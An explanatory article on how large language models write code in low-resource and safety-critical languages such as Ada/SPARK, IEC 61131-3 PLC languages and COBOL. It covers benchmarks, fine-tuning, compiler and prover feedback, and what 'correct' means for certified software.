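# AI code generation in Ada, PLC languages, COBOL and certified avionics and medical software

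## The languages, the systems they run, and how a model writes code for them

In AI code generation, a large language model (LLM), which is trained to predict text, writes a computer program from a request in ordinary language. Most research on it concerns popular languages such as Python and Java, which have vast amounts of public code. Much of the software that flies aircraft, runs water plants and pays pensions is instead written in Ada and its subset SPARK, the languages of industrial controllers, COBOL, or C and C++ under strict coding rules. Most of these are low-resource languages, which means a model has little public code to learn from. OpenAI's *Advancing coding in low‑resource programming languages*, published in October 2026, puts COBOL, Fortran and Visual Basic in this class and notes that essential services around the world depend on them.

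### The languages and their uses

Ada came out of the US Department of Defense. Hackaday's *Why Ada Is the Language You Want to Be Programming Your Systems* (2019) describes how the department set up a group of military and academic experts, who drew up a list of requirements and picked candidate languages to meet it. The resulting language is strict. For an altitude, an Ada programmer will normally declare a type limited to, say, 0 to 60,000 feet, where a C programmer would use a plain integer. The compiler and the running program can then catch values outside that range.

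Hackaday reports that Ada code controls the Ariane 4 and 5 rockets and many satellites, as well as avionics and air traffic control systems. Airbus Helicopters chose Ada for new software components, according to *Industries and Customer Projects*, a page by AdaCore, which sells Ada tools. Klein's *Use of Ada in Lockheed Martin for Air Traffic Management and Beyond* describes extensive use of the language in the US aviation authority's airspace management systems. The list *Who's Using Ada?* includes the Gripen fighter's flight control system, and Defense Advancement's *AdaCore Software Development Tools Used for Advanced Air Defense System* (2022) reports that Rheinmetall uses Ada to steer and monitor air defence guns. The evidence for rail is older. In a list posted in 1993, Feldman reported that the manufacturer GEC Alsthom was committed to using Ada for parts of the French high-speed network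 and the Channel Tunnel.

SPARK is the subset of Ada that a tool can check by mathematical proof. It leaves out features that would make automatic proof impractical, and it lets the programmer attach a contract to each subprogram, stating what the subprogram requires of its inputs and guarantees about its results. The tool, GNATprove, turns the code and contracts into statements called proof obligations, which automatic provers then try to prove. Teams choose how much to prove, from the absence of run-time errors up to complete functional behaviour. SPARK dates from 1987, and the Eurofighter Typhoon programme chose it for its highest-risk software. Since 2011, British air traffic controllers have used a SPARK system of more than 200,000 lines that predicts flight paths and detects conflicts between them.

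A programmable logic controller (PLC) is an industrial computer that controls equipment such as conveyor belts and presses in a factory, pumps and valves in a waterworks, or switchgear and auxiliary equipment in a power station. It works in repeated scans, and in each scan it reads its inputs, runs its program and sets its outputs. The International Electrotechnical Commission defines PLC languages in its standard IEC 61131-3. The current edition, IEC (2025), has one textual language, Structured Text, which resembles Pascal, and two graphical ones. Ladder diagram imitates the relay circuits that PLCs replaced, and function block diagram shows a program as boxes joined by wires. The standard also includes sequential function chart, a notation for organising a program internally. The previous edition, IEC (2013), included a second textual language, Instruction List, which engineers who maintain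 older plants still encounter.

COBOL, the Common Business-Oriented Language, dates from the late 1950s. Its designers wanted programs to read almost like English prose, and it handles exact decimal arithmetic well, which matters for adding up money. Airlines, banks and insurers rely on COBOL and IBM mainframes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's new AI tool can write 67-year-old COBOL code*. Insurance Journal's *The Race to Fix Aging Computer Systems Heats Up With AI’s Help* (2025) also lists airline ticketing, online banking and pension payments among the services that run on decades-old code, though it names COBOL only for government systems. One of those systems belongs to the US Social Security Administration. Its Office of the Inspector General reported that the agency processed retirement and disability claims in COBOL and had more than 60 million lines of it in June 2010.

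Figures for COBOL's total reach are much less reliable. IBM credits the language with more than 40% of online banking systems, 80% of in-person credit card transactions and 95% of cash machine transactions, but it sells the mainframes and so has a commercial interest in these figures. OpenAI repeats the 40% figure but links to IBM's page as its source, so this is not an independent estimate. *COBOLAssist* (Dau, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of about 220 billion lines in use. It also explains that COBOL counts as a low-resource language despite all this code because there are few open-source repositories and public datasets. The banks and agencies that own most of the code have kept it private.

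Much of the software in avionics and medical devices, such as flight computers, infusion pumps and ventilators, is written in C, C++ or Ada with the riskier features ruled out. The MISRA C guidelines, which began in the car industry, forbid recursion and the standard functions for allocating memory while a program runs, because both make it hard to know in advance how much memory the program will need. Lockheed Martin's C++ rules for the F-35 fighter ban exceptions, a mechanism that can make a program's path hard to follow. Ada has a restricted profile called Ravenscar, which limits concurrent tasks to forms whose timing engineers can analyse. C and C++ are a partial exception to the scarcity of public code. LLMs are trained on an enormous amount of C, but most of it was not written to follow rules like these, and device makers seldom publish the code that does.

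### What makes software safety-critical

Engineers call software safety-critical when its failure could kill or injure people, or seriously damage property or the environment. The term describes how software is used, so no language is safety-critical in itself. A routine that averages three temperature readings is harmless in a weather display, but if it failed in an incubator for newborn babies, a child could overheat. The risk from a PLC also depends on its use. One that folds cartons can only ruin cardboard if it fails, provided that something else keeps hands out of the machine, but the failure of one that cuts the gas to a burner when the flame goes out could lead to an explosion.

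Standards bodies grade software by how much harm its failure could cause. The main avionics standard, DO-178C, has five levels, from software whose failure would be catastrophic for the aircraft to software whose failure would have no effect on safety. Developers have to produce more evidence for software whose failure could do more harm.

COBOL rarely controls machinery, and by this definition most COBOL is not safety-critical. It belongs beside the others because it shares their shortage of public code and because its failures do real damage, usually lost money or a lost service. One well-measured case is the US unemployment insurance system, where claims rose sharply in March 2020. Navarrete (2025), in *COBOLing Together UI Benefits*, compared states that processed claims in COBOL with states that had more modern systems. In the COBOL states, the share of claims delayed by more than 70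 days rose by at least 2.1 percentage points, and card spending fell by 2.8 percentage points relative to the other states. COBOL itself may not be the cause. The version of *COBOLing Together UI Benefits* on the Brookings Institution's site uses COBOL as a proxy for a state's failure to modernise its system, and an old system can be slow for many reasons. Still, ten weeks without income is a serious harm to a household, even if it would not count as a safety failure in engineering.

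### How a model writes code

An LLM writes a program the way it writes a letter, one small piece of text at a time. The pieces, called tokens, are words, parts of words or symbols. Given the request and everything written so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, the software picks one, and the process repeats until the program is complete. The probability of a whole program is therefore the product of many small ones:

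P(program | request) = P(t₁ | request) × P(t₂ | request, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | request, t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

where t₁ to tₙ are the tokens in order. After `if Level > Limit`, a model that is writing Ada should put nearly all of its probability on `then`. In Python it should put it on a colon. The model acquired these preferences from the code in its training text, and later training adjusted them, for example by rewarding programs that passed tests. Modern models also write out some reasoning before they answer, which often helps. But none of this involves looking anything up in a language manual or running the result. If the model answers once and stops, whatever it wrote is what the user gets.

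A coding agent is an LLM that can run tools, such as compilers, tests and provers, and revise its code in response. An agent can be very simple. The developer Simon Willison found that the software behind one coding benchmark was a loop around a model with a single tool, which runs commands in a terminal. With that tool, the model can compile a program, read the errors and try again.

COBOLAssist, built by Dau and colleagues, is a narrow example of such a loop. The model writes a COBOL program from a description of the task, and the free compiler GnuCOBOL tries to compile it. If compilation fails, the system sends the model the program and the compiler's error log in a new request for a corrected version. The cycle ends when the program compiles or after a fixed number of attempts.

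Which errors an agent can fix depends on which ones its tools can detect. COBOLAssist stops once a program compiles, so it does not catch a wrong interest calculation in code that compiles. An agent that also runs tests might catch this error, if somebody has written a test for it. Access to tools also matters. Anyone can download GnuCOBOL, but many PLC manufacturers supply their compilers only inside licensed engineering software, and outside researchers cannot borrow a bank's mainframe. For these reasons, a model's score on single answers is a rather weak guide to how well the same model works as an agent.

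### Five meanings of "correct"

People who say that generated code "works" can mean at least five things. Suppose a small PLC program fills a water tank. It must run a pump until a switch at the top of the tank signals that the water has reached it, and then stop the pump.

The weakest claim about a generated program is that it compiles, which means the compiler has checked its grammar, names and types and can translate it into something a machine will run. Researchers report the compilation rate, the share of generated programs that the compiler accepts. A program that compiles can still do the wrong thing, such as starting the pump that fills a tank when the tank is full and stopping it when the tank is empty.

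Next, the program can pass tests, in which someone chooses inputs, works out the correct outputs and compares them with the program's. The usual score is pass@1, the share of tasks for which a single generated program passes the tests. Researchers who generate several programs per task estimate pass@1 by calculating the fraction that pass for each task and averaging those fractions. Suppose a model writes one program for each of 200 tasks, of which 160 compile and 110 pass. Its compilation rate is 80% and its pass@1 is 55%. The 25-point difference represents programs that compile but do the wrong thing. A program that fails to compile also fails its tests, so pass@1 can't exceed the compilation rate on the same set of programs.

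Pass@1 scores can be hard to compare for two reasons. First, Dau and colleagues report them both for first attempts and after their repair loop, when the single program being scored may have been through several drafts. Second, some tests are stricter than others. In *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) run PLC programs beside a reference program and compare every output after every scan, while a more lenient test might check only the outputs at the end. They caution that a pass shows agreement on the scenarios supplied, not complete correctness or physical safety.

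Proof goes further than testing because it covers every input the contract allows, including those no tester thought of. For the tank, the contract might state that whenever the switch is on, the pump command is off by the time the program finishes. If the prover discharges every proof obligation, no combination of inputs can break that rule, as long as the assumptions behind the proof hold. The difficulty is then in writing the right contract. A program that never starts the pump would satisfy this one. A contract can also contradict itself, in which case a prover can derive anything from it, or it can describe the real world incorrectly.

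Because of that last possibility, a program can be proved correct and still do the wrong thing in the physical plant. The level switch may jam, or the pump may take some seconds to run down while the tank overflows. A test on a desktop computer will often miss such problems. The one that Chen and colleagues built runs on a virtual clock, and they note that real timing needs separate measurement. The first Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds after launch in June 1996 for a reason of this kind. Its guidance system reused Ada code from Ariane 4, in which one value, related to horizontal speed, had always fitted into 16 bits. Ariane 5 flew a different trajectory, the value grew too large, and the guidance units shut down. Engineers look for such mismatches with simulators, then with trials on the actual hardware, and finally by starting up the plant under supervision.

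Finally, a certifier has to accept the software, and judges the evidence as much as the code. An aviation authority will want to see the requirements, which code meets each one, who reviewed it and how thoroughly the tests exercised it. A tank program that has run for years without a fault could still fail such an assessment if nobody kept the records. Certified software, meanwhile, sometimes turns out to contain faults. Certifiers do not always expect a proof, and developers have gained approval for most certified avionics code with reviews and tests alone.

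## Why scarce training data produces faulty code, and what makes up for it

A model learns which token is likely to come next from its training text, so the amount of text in each language matters. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota, 2026) reports how many public GitHub repositories several languages had in July 2025: 21.5 million for Python, 517,000 for the scripting language Lua and 22,200 for Racket, a relative of Lisp. Gleam had 2,900 and MoonBit had 400. Both became stable enough for general use only in 2024, and the paper calls them "no-resource" languages because models have had almost no training in them.

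### How habits from other languages get into the code

An LLM uses the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts, to write Python, C and Ada. Much of what it learns from Python, such as how to search a list or structure a loop, therefore carries over to other languages, but problems arise where the languages differ.

Ada uses `/=` to test whether two values are unequal, while Python, C and Java use `!=`. A model trained on plenty of Ada would put almost all its probability on `/=` when the preceding code looks like Ada. With little Ada in the training text, that context affects the prediction less, and `!=` keeps some of the probability it gained from millions of other programs. If the model picks `!=`, the compiler rejects the whole program.

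These small risks add up over a whole program. If each token independently has a probability ε of coming from another language, a program of n tokens contains no such tokens with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. For 300 tokens, that is about 74% when ε is 0.1%, but only 5% when ε is 1%. Real errors are not independent, because a model that slips into Python once is likely to do so again, but the calculation helps explain how a model can get 99% of tokens right and still fail nearly every task.

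An earlier study, *Enhancing Code Generation for Low-Resource Languages* (Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota, 2025), found such borrowing in programs written in the language Julia. They called a function named `push`, as it is in many popular languages, but Julia's is named `push!`. *Can LLM Coding Assistants Support Emerging Programming Languages?* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5, on 248 tasks in Cangjie, a language released in 2024 for Huawei's HarmonyOS. More than four-fifths of the failed programs contained foreign syntax that the Cangjie compiler would not accept. In several cases, giving the model a correct Python solution to translate lowered the compilation rate, because it pulled the model further towards Python. Translating working programs into a rare language is likely to have some of the same effect.

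A compiler will catch errors like these, but it can miss mistakes that don't break a language's grammar. In the 2025 study, the model DeepSeek Coder 33B had to write a function that searches a list of strings and returns those containing a given piece of text. Its Python and Lua versions were correct. Its version in R, a language for statistics, returned a null object when it should have returned an empty list, and otherwise returned the wrong kind of collection. Similar mistakes are possible in Ada. Python numbers the items in a list from 0, while an Ada programmer chooses the number an array starts from. A loop that starts at 0 on an array that starts at 1 can compile and then fail when the program runs.

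Syntax errors make up a larger share of failures in languages with less public code. Giagnorio and colleagues found that they accounted for about two-thirds of GPT-4o's failures in Gleam and MoonBit, and 90% of o3-mini's in Gleam. In languages with a moderate amount of public code, such as Lua, R and Racket, the share was typically below 10%. The remaining failures in those languages occur in code with valid syntax, and many appear only when the program runs.

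The number of repositories in a language is only a rough guide to how well a model will write it. Models score better on Lua than on R, though R has almost twice as many repositories. Lua looks more like Python, and R programmers mostly analyse data, so their code gives a model fewer examples of general programming.

### Missing idioms and missing abilities

When a model fails a task in a rare language, it may not know an idiom of the language, or it may be unable to solve the problem in any language. One way to tell is to set the same task in a language the model handles well. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) did this with 80 short problems and five esoteric languages, which their inventors made deliberately strange. The best models, among them GPT-5.4, solved all 80 in Python and JavaScript, so they could evidently work out the solutions. No model solved more than 11.2% in any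 of the esoteric languages, even with examples or several rounds of error messages. But a language such as Brainfuck, which has only eight commands, would be awkward even for someone who knew it well, so the experiment can't separate unfamiliarity with a language from the difficulty of using it.

An experiment with SPARK separates the two better. It builds on vericoding, in which a model receives a formal specification and must write code that a prover accepts. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) presents 12,504 specifications in three languages, none of them SPARK. In 2026 a programmer who had used Ada since 1987 wrote a SPARK track for the benchmark and described the results in a forum post, *SPARK is now in the vericoding benchmark*. The track has 26 tasks translated from Dafny, a language designed for proof, and GNATprove accepts a reference solution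 for every one. The checking script rejects submissions that make the prover assume the answer or that turn off SPARK checking.

The model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, is small enough to run on one desktop graphics card. It solved none of the 26 tasks, even with five attempts at each and the prover's feedback between attempts. Every failure had the same cause, a missing array initialisation. GNATprove requires a program to give data a value before reading it, and SPARK programmers often follow the convention of setting a whole array at once, for example with `(others => 0)`, before a loop fills in the real values. The model missed this convention, but in 22 of the 26 tasks it wrote a sound loop invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass through a loop. Finding one usually requires understanding why the algorithm works.

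The author then gave the model a short description of the idiom in ordinary prose. Successive rounds improved the prose and left the code alone, and the model solved 25 of 26 tasks. That score needs several caveats, most of which the author supplied:

- With the prose frozen and one attempt per task, the model solved 19 of 26.
- Four of the tasks were close relatives of ones that had shaped the prose. Without them, the scores are 15 of 22 with frozen prose and 21 of 22 with the improving rounds.
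- Four of the six further successes after the first 19 came from prose that the author had written for earlier work.
- One hard task gave way only after somebody read a known-good answer, so the author left it out of the count.

A later post by the same author, *A benchmark for SPARK proof work*, reported that translating the task set had exposed defects in it. Four tasks had contradictory specifications that no program could meet, and another was unprovable because of code the model was not allowed to edit. The exact size of the improvement is therefore doubtful, and it comes from one small model and one set of tasks, but even the most cautious figure, 15 of 22, is well above zero.

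Written advice helps much less when the model has to build something complicated to follow it. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) reports that the strongest agents seldom wrote Brainfuck directly and instead wrote Python programs that generated it. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a weaker agent, solved 12 of 80 Brainfuck problems both with and without a description of this strategy. When it was also given a small library of working helper code, with no solutions in it, it solved 64. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 4 to 7 with the same library. It seems that Sonnet mainly needed the helper code, while Haiku couldn't make good use of it.

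### Prompts, synthetic data and further training

A user can supply what a model is missing by putting examples or documentation in the prompt, or a developer can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the rare language. Giagnorio and colleagues compared the two approaches on R and Racket in a 2025 study subtitled *No Silver Bullet*. They used other researchers' translations of HumanEval, a standard set of short Python problems, and generated 50 programs for each of 161 tasks. Three kinds of prompt contained solved examples, example translations from Python, or rules for translating from Python. Both kinds of fine-tuning used about 37,600 R functions and 40,500 Racket functions, and one first trained the model to translate Python. The table shows pass@1, in per cent, for the best prompt and the best fine-tuning method on four of the six models.

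| Model | Language | As released | Best prompt | Best training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder 1B | R | 13.9 | 14.1 | 16.7 |
| DeepSeek Coder 1B | Racket | 7.0 | 8.4 | 18.4 |
| DeepSeek Coder 7B | R | 29.6 | 32.1 | 26.4 |
| DeepSeek Coder 7B | Racket | 20.4 | 24.6 | 31.7 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | R | 30.2 | 38.3 | 25.8 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | Racket | 32.5 | 36.3 | 28.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | R | 32.7 | 41.1 | not possible |
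| GitHub Copilot | Racket | 24.3 | 27.1 | not possible |

Training more than doubled the smallest model's score in Racket, but it made the 33B model worse in both languages. The researchers suggest that the dataset was too small to usefully update so many weights and that training on it damaged what the model had already learned. Prompts barely helped the smallest model but helped the larger ones more. All these models are old, and the scores themselves are weak evidence about current ones.

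The training functions came from MultiPL-T, a method for making training data where little exists (Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues, 2024, *Knowledge Transfer from High-Resource to Low-Resource Programming Languages for Code LLMs*). It starts from Python functions with comments. A model writes tests for them, and the method discards faulty tests and functions that the tests barely exercise. The model then translates each remaining function into the rare language, often wrongly. A simple compiler translates the tests, and only functions that pass them stay in the dataset. This produced tens of thousands of training items for Julia, Lua, OCaml, R and Racket, and models trained on them beat other fine-tuned versions of the same base models. The method is limited for industrial languages because it can only produce the kinds of program that people write in Python, and few of those read sensors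 once per scan or process fixed-width bank records.

*Synthetic Function Demonstrations Improve Generation in Low-Resource Programming Languages* (McKenna, Xu and colleagues) reports that generated textbook-style demonstrations of a language's library functions are good material for fine-tuning. *Agnostics* (2025) describes a training method that needs no example programs in the target language, because it runs the model's attempts and rewards those that give the right output. The paper reports that this method produced the best open models under 16 billion parameters for Lua, R, Julia, OCaml and Fortran.

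For languages that models hardly know, training has a clearer advantage than it had in R and Racket. Giagnorio and colleagues tried several remedies on Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B. On the hardest MoonBit tasks, the model's pass@1 was 0.9% as released, 5.8% with five examples in the prompt and 7.1% with retrieved documentation. Fine-tuning on pairs of descriptions and functions raised it to 10.9%. With further pre-training, in which the model learns to predict raw code and documentation, it reached 25.9%. Further pre-training could use whole files, whereas fine-tuning could use only functions that came with a description.

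Further pre-training works best on a base model, one that has not yet learned to follow instructions. To restore that ability cheaply, the researchers took the difference between the weights of the public instruction-following model and those of its base version, and added it to their own model:

new weights = further-trained base + (instruction model − original base)

This raised the MoonBit score to 32.6% and the corresponding Gleam score from 12.5% to 26.1%. The method needs no expensive instruction training, and ordinary processors can do the subtraction and addition.

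These results matter to organisations with large private archives, such as the owners of most COBOL. The MoonBit training set had only 13.7 million tokens. At roughly ten tokens a line, the Social Security Administration's 60 million lines of COBOL would be more than 40 times as many. A bank or a controls manufacturer could train a model on its own archive without publishing any of it. The model might not need to be large. *Teaching LLMs a Low-Resource Language* describes models for the language Pharo that are small enough to suggest code in real time inside a code editor. However, a private archive may contain decades of outdated habits and faults, which a model will learn along with the language.

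### Feedback from tools

A model can get information about a language's rules from compilers, interpreters and provers while it works. *Adapting Language Models for Low-Resource Programming Languages* (2025), by Mukul Singh and colleagues at Microsoft, compared four ways of adapting models: retrieving documentation or code, agent designs, tool calling, and generation guided by feedback. It found tool calling particularly effective for low-resource languages, more so than for common ones. Common languages gained more from retrieval and agent designs, probably because the models were already proficient in them.

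In Cangjie, the best agent had the highest pass@1 of any method that Cheng and colleagues tried, but it used 10 to 120 times as many tokens as a single prompt. Weaker agents did worse than a single request to the same model with a concise syntax reference attached. That reference covered 20 topics in 2,146 tokens, a few pages of text, and of the prompts tested, it gave the best accuracy relative to the tokens used. In the SPARK experiment, too, a short description achieved what five rounds of prover feedback could not. It therefore makes sense to write the reference sheet before adding an agent.

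A strong agent can get much more from its tools. In the first esoteric-language tests, GPT-5.4 received up to five rounds of interpreter feedback and solved at most 6.2% of the Brainfuck problems and none in Whitespace, a language made of spaces, tabs and line breaks. Sharma and colleagues tested the same model on the same problems as an agent that could run programs without limit, keep files from one problem to the next and submit three answers. It solved 98.8% in Brainfuck and 100% in Whitespace.

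Much of the improvement in Brainfuck came from writing programs in a familiar language that generated the Brainfuck code. When the researchers forbade this, GPT-5.4 solved 29 of the 80 problems instead of 79, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 27 instead of 64. Extra runs of the interpreter helped agents that were already making progress but did almost nothing for the weakest. Generated code can also be much longer. In one case, the program Opus wrote directly was 1,884 bytes and failed, while the generated one that passed was 24,500 bytes, thirteen times as long. That is a serious drawback where an engineer has to review every line.

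### Whether the gap is closing

The gap has narrowed on short tasks. On the HumanEval problems in the 2025 study, GitHub Copilot scored 61.7% in Python and 24.7% in Racket, a gap of 37 points. On nearly the same problems in the 2026 study, o3-mini, which OpenAI released in early 2025, scored 96.8% and 79.7%, a gap of 17 points. But on the harder tasks in the 2026 study, o3-mini's gap between Python and Racket was still 37 points, while its gap between Python and Haskell, another language with relatively little public code, was only 5.

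Models can perform unevenly even across languages with abundant public code. *Multi-LCB* (Ivanova, Zadorozhny et al., 2026) tested 24 open models on identical contest problems in 12 popular languages. GPT-OSS-120B scored between 66% and 72% in ten of them, but OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B scored 64.4% in Python and 2.8% in Rust. Part of the gap must therefore come from what model developers emphasise in training, which they could change without finding new code.

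Agents from early 2026 varied widely in how well they handled four esoteric languages. Sharma and colleagues measured averages of 99.7% for GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, 86.9% for Claude Opus 4.6, 24.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 11.3% for Kimi K2.5. All six agents they tested scored within 7 points of one another on SWE-bench Verified, a popular test made from real Python projects. Stronger models have come out since. A company that must keep its code in-house and run a small model locally can't assume that it will match the top scores, even if its model does well in Python.

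None of these comparisons includes Ada, a PLC language or COBOL, though some of these languages have separate tests. *COBOL-Coder* (2026), for instance, cites two benchmarks that adapt modern coding tests to COBOL. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) shows that agents can produce a large amount of checked code in a rare language. GNATprove discharged 49,280 proof obligations for the paper's Ada/SPARK security software. There is no matching figure for a common language, so this result can't show how much of the gap remains.

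Proof scores are hard to compare across languages. Bursuc and colleagues reported success rates of 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus, which adds proof to Rust, and 27% in Lean, a proof assistant. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AlgoVeri* that existing benchmarks of this kind set very different tasks in each language, so their scores are not directly comparable.

Even a shared task can change when it is translated between languages. The SPARK track includes one, a running product of a list of numbers, that eight of nine leading models had solved in Dafny and none in Verus or Lean. Dafny's integers have no upper limit, but the other versions used bounded integers, so the models also had to prove that the product would never grow too large. In SPARK, three models of very different sizes were given the correct loop invariant and wrote the right algorithm. GNATprove still rejected their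 code because the proof needed a mathematical fact that the prover did not have.

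## Ada and SPARK: generated code checked by a prover

A coding agent that writes SPARK can run GNATprove itself and revise its code until the proof succeeds. The value of the result depends heavily on which properties someone has specified for GNATprove to check.

### How GNATprove checks a program

*Verifying LLM-Generated Code in the Context of Software Verification with Ada/SPARK* (Cramer and McIntyre, 2025) describes three stages in GNATprove's analysis. GNATprove first checks that the code stays within the SPARK subset. It then analyses data flow to find problems such as variables that are read before they are set. Finally, it generates proof obligations and passes them to automatic provers.

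Some obligations come from the rules of Ada. Wherever a program could fail while running, for instance by dividing by zero, reading past the end of an array or computing a number too large for its type, GNATprove generates a statement that this cannot happen. Other obligations come from contracts. A contract's requirements are its preconditions, and its guarantees are its postconditions. For a subprogram with precondition P and postcondition Q, the obligation is roughly:

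for every input x, if P(x) is true, then Q(x, r) is true, where r is the result of running the body on x

Cramer and McIntyre give the example of a function that returns x − y. If the precondition is x > y, the postcondition that the result is greater than 0 follows by simple algebra.

GNATprove checks one subprogram at a time. It assumes the precondition while proving the body, and must prove the precondition at each call. IEEE SecDev's *SPARK Tutorial Slides* (2019) show a procedure that replaces one character in a string of five. GNATprove proves the precondition for a call that replaces character 2. For a second call, which tries to replace character 10, it reports that it cannot prove the index is within the string and gives 10 as a counterexample. An agent can act on this message far more easily than on a report of failure without details.

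Provers may fail to prove a true statement because they ran out of time or lacked some fact, so an unproved obligation does not always indicate a bug. This often happens with loops, because the prover needs a loop invariant. Cramer and McIntyre show a procedure that doubles a number X by adding 2 to a result X times. The invariant is that the result equals twice the number of passes so far, so after X passes it must be 2X.

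SPARK users describe how much they have proved with five levels, which AdaCore drew up with the French defence and aerospace company Thales:

| Level | What the team has established |
|---|---|
| Stone | The code is valid SPARK |
| Bronze | The program sets its data before reading it, and data flows as declared |
| Silver | The program has no run-time errors |
| Gold | The program also has certain key properties that the team chose |
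| Platinum | The program does everything in a full functional specification |

For example, a sorting procedure proved at Silver will never overflow or read outside its array, but it might not sort anything. A Gold contract could require the output to be in order, but a procedure that fills the array with zeros would satisfy it. A Platinum contract would also require the output to contain the same items as the input. Each level takes more work than the one below, and Chapman, Dross and colleagues argue in *Co-Developing Programs and Their Proof of Correctness* (2024) that industrial adoption depends on choosing the right level for each project.

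### An addition that GNATprove cannot prove

Even Silver can be out of reach if a program uses the wrong types. Suppose an aircraft has two fuel tanks, and a function adds up the fuel in them. A model that has read mostly C++ might write this:

```ada
function Total (Left, Right : Integer) return Integer is
  (Left + Right);
```

With the GNAT compiler, an `Integer` normally has 32 bits and can hold values from −2³¹ to 2³¹ − 1, or about 2.1 billion either side of zero. The obligation for the addition is:

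for all Left and Right from −2³¹ to 2³¹ − 1, −2³¹ ≤ Left + Right ≤ 2³¹ − 1

If `Left` is 2,147,483,647 and `Right` is 1, their sum is one more than the integer type can hold, so GNATprove reports that the overflow check might fail. Giving it more time won't help, because the code allows these values even though no aircraft carries two billion litres of fuel.

An Ada programmer would normally give the tanks a range:

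```ada
subtype Tank_Litres  is Integer range 0 .. 20_000;
subtype Total_Litres is Integer range 0 .. 40_000;

function Total (Left, Right : Tank_Litres) return Total_Litres is
  (Left + Right);
```

The prover can now assume that each input is between 0 and 20,000. The sum is therefore between 0 and 40,000, which fits both in 32 bits and in the range declared for the result, so the proof succeeds. If the function returned `Tank_Litres` instead, GNATprove would reject it, because two tanks holding 15,000 litres each would give a sum of 30,000, which is above that type's limit of 20,000.

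A precondition can do the same job. The doubling procedure that Cramer and McIntyre print accepts any natural number X, so the result would overflow for a large enough X. Requiring X to be at most half the largest integer prevents the overflow.

In both cases, callers must respect the limit, and GNATprove checks that they do. If the number comes from a sensor, the code has to test the reading or an engineer has to justify the assumed range. If the real tank holds 25,000 litres, a limit of 20,000 is wrong, and GNATprove will not detect the error.

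### Conflicting scores for Ada and SPARK

Cramer and McIntyre tested whether GPT-4o could supply missing annotations in SPARK code. They created 71 tasks by removing some of the loop invariants and assertions from 16 programs that GNATprove could already verify. Their tool, Marmaragan, prompted GPT-4o to add annotations without changing what the code did, ran GNATprove on the results, and in most runs sent failures back to GPT-4o with the prover's messages.

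GPT-4o solved 36 of the 71 tasks (50.7%) in at least one of five runs, with up to 12 attempts per task in each run. It solved 24 in the best single run and 26 (37%) in a repeat with the same settings. It restored a single missing assertion in all seven tasks of that kind, but succeeded in only 5 of the 14 tasks where every annotation was missing. People had written all the code and contracts beforehand. The model dates from May 2024 and had a much narrower job than agents had two years later, so these scores are now of historical interest.

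The figures for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, are harder to interpret. In *Steelman*, a thread on a forum for Ada programmers, a user called clanker-lover presented an open 14-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to write Ada. The user had built it because leading models wrote Ada that looked plausible but would not compile. To compare the models, the user gave each one 923 prompts and counted how many answers compiled on the first try. A later post in the thread reports a newer version's results on 19 SPARK tasks, apparently from AdaCore's public benchmark, ada_eval.

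| Measure | Steelman | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled, 923 Ada prompts | 68.6% | 40.3% |
| Built, 19 SPARK tasks | 58% | 84% |
| Proved, 19 SPARK tasks | 16% | 47% |
| Passed tests, 19 SPARK tasks | 53% | 63% |

Opus's code compiled far less often than Steelman's on the first set and far more often on the second. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the jump from 40% to 84%, because even with only 19 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the 84% starts at about 62%. The 47% proof rate is much less certain, with an interval from about 27% to 68%.

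The two sets contain different kinds of task. The 923 prompts asked for Ada 2022, the newest version of the language, and clanker-lover had trained Steelman on Ada 2022 code from the same project. At least one of the SPARK tasks comes from HumanEval and asks only for a function that truncates a number. Short functions leave less room for the errors that clanker-lover saw most often, such as calling packages that don't exist, passing the wrong type or breaking Ada's rules about which names are visible where. Few of the failures were syntax errors, which makes Ada more like R and Racket than Gleam, where models struggled with the grammar. Unlike R, however, Ada has a compiler that catches many of the mistakes that would appear in R only when the program ran.

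Scoring on the first compilation is also harsh, because an otherwise good program fails if it is missing one `with` clause, the line that makes a package available. GNAT also expects each program unit to be in its own file with a matching name, so a correct answer with two units in one file could fail if the scoring script didn't split it. An experienced Ada programmer might have noticed such a problem, but clanker-lover said that Ada was not their trade. The SPARK scores measure different things. Opus passed the tests on 12 tasks and completed the proof on 9, so at least three programs passed their tests without a full proof.

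Access to tools could matter more than either of these. If a model had a 40% chance of writing a program that compiles, at least one of four independent attempts would compile 87% of the time (1 − 0.6⁴). Real attempts are not independent, because a model will fail on some prompts every time, but an agent that reads the compiler's messages should do better than one that starts over each time.

AdaCore's staff work with agents of this kind. In *Best LLMs for ADA (SPARK)*, a hobbyist asked which models to use. One reply, apparently from Mark Hermeling, AdaCore's head of technical marketing, called the leading models fantastically good but noted that its benchmarks, in ada_eval, were small problems. It recommends giving the agent a single command to run after every step, which builds the program, checks for formatting warnings, attempts the Silver proof and runs the tests. In a mid-2026 thread,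 *How to easily use AI Skills with your Ada projects*, Hermeling was similarly impressed by how well models raised Ada code to Silver, provided that the task was small and came with good tests. Neither post gives a score, and both are later than Steelman's first results, so newer models may explain part of the difference. Separating the effect of newer models from that of the tools would require running the same model on the same tasks with and without the tools.

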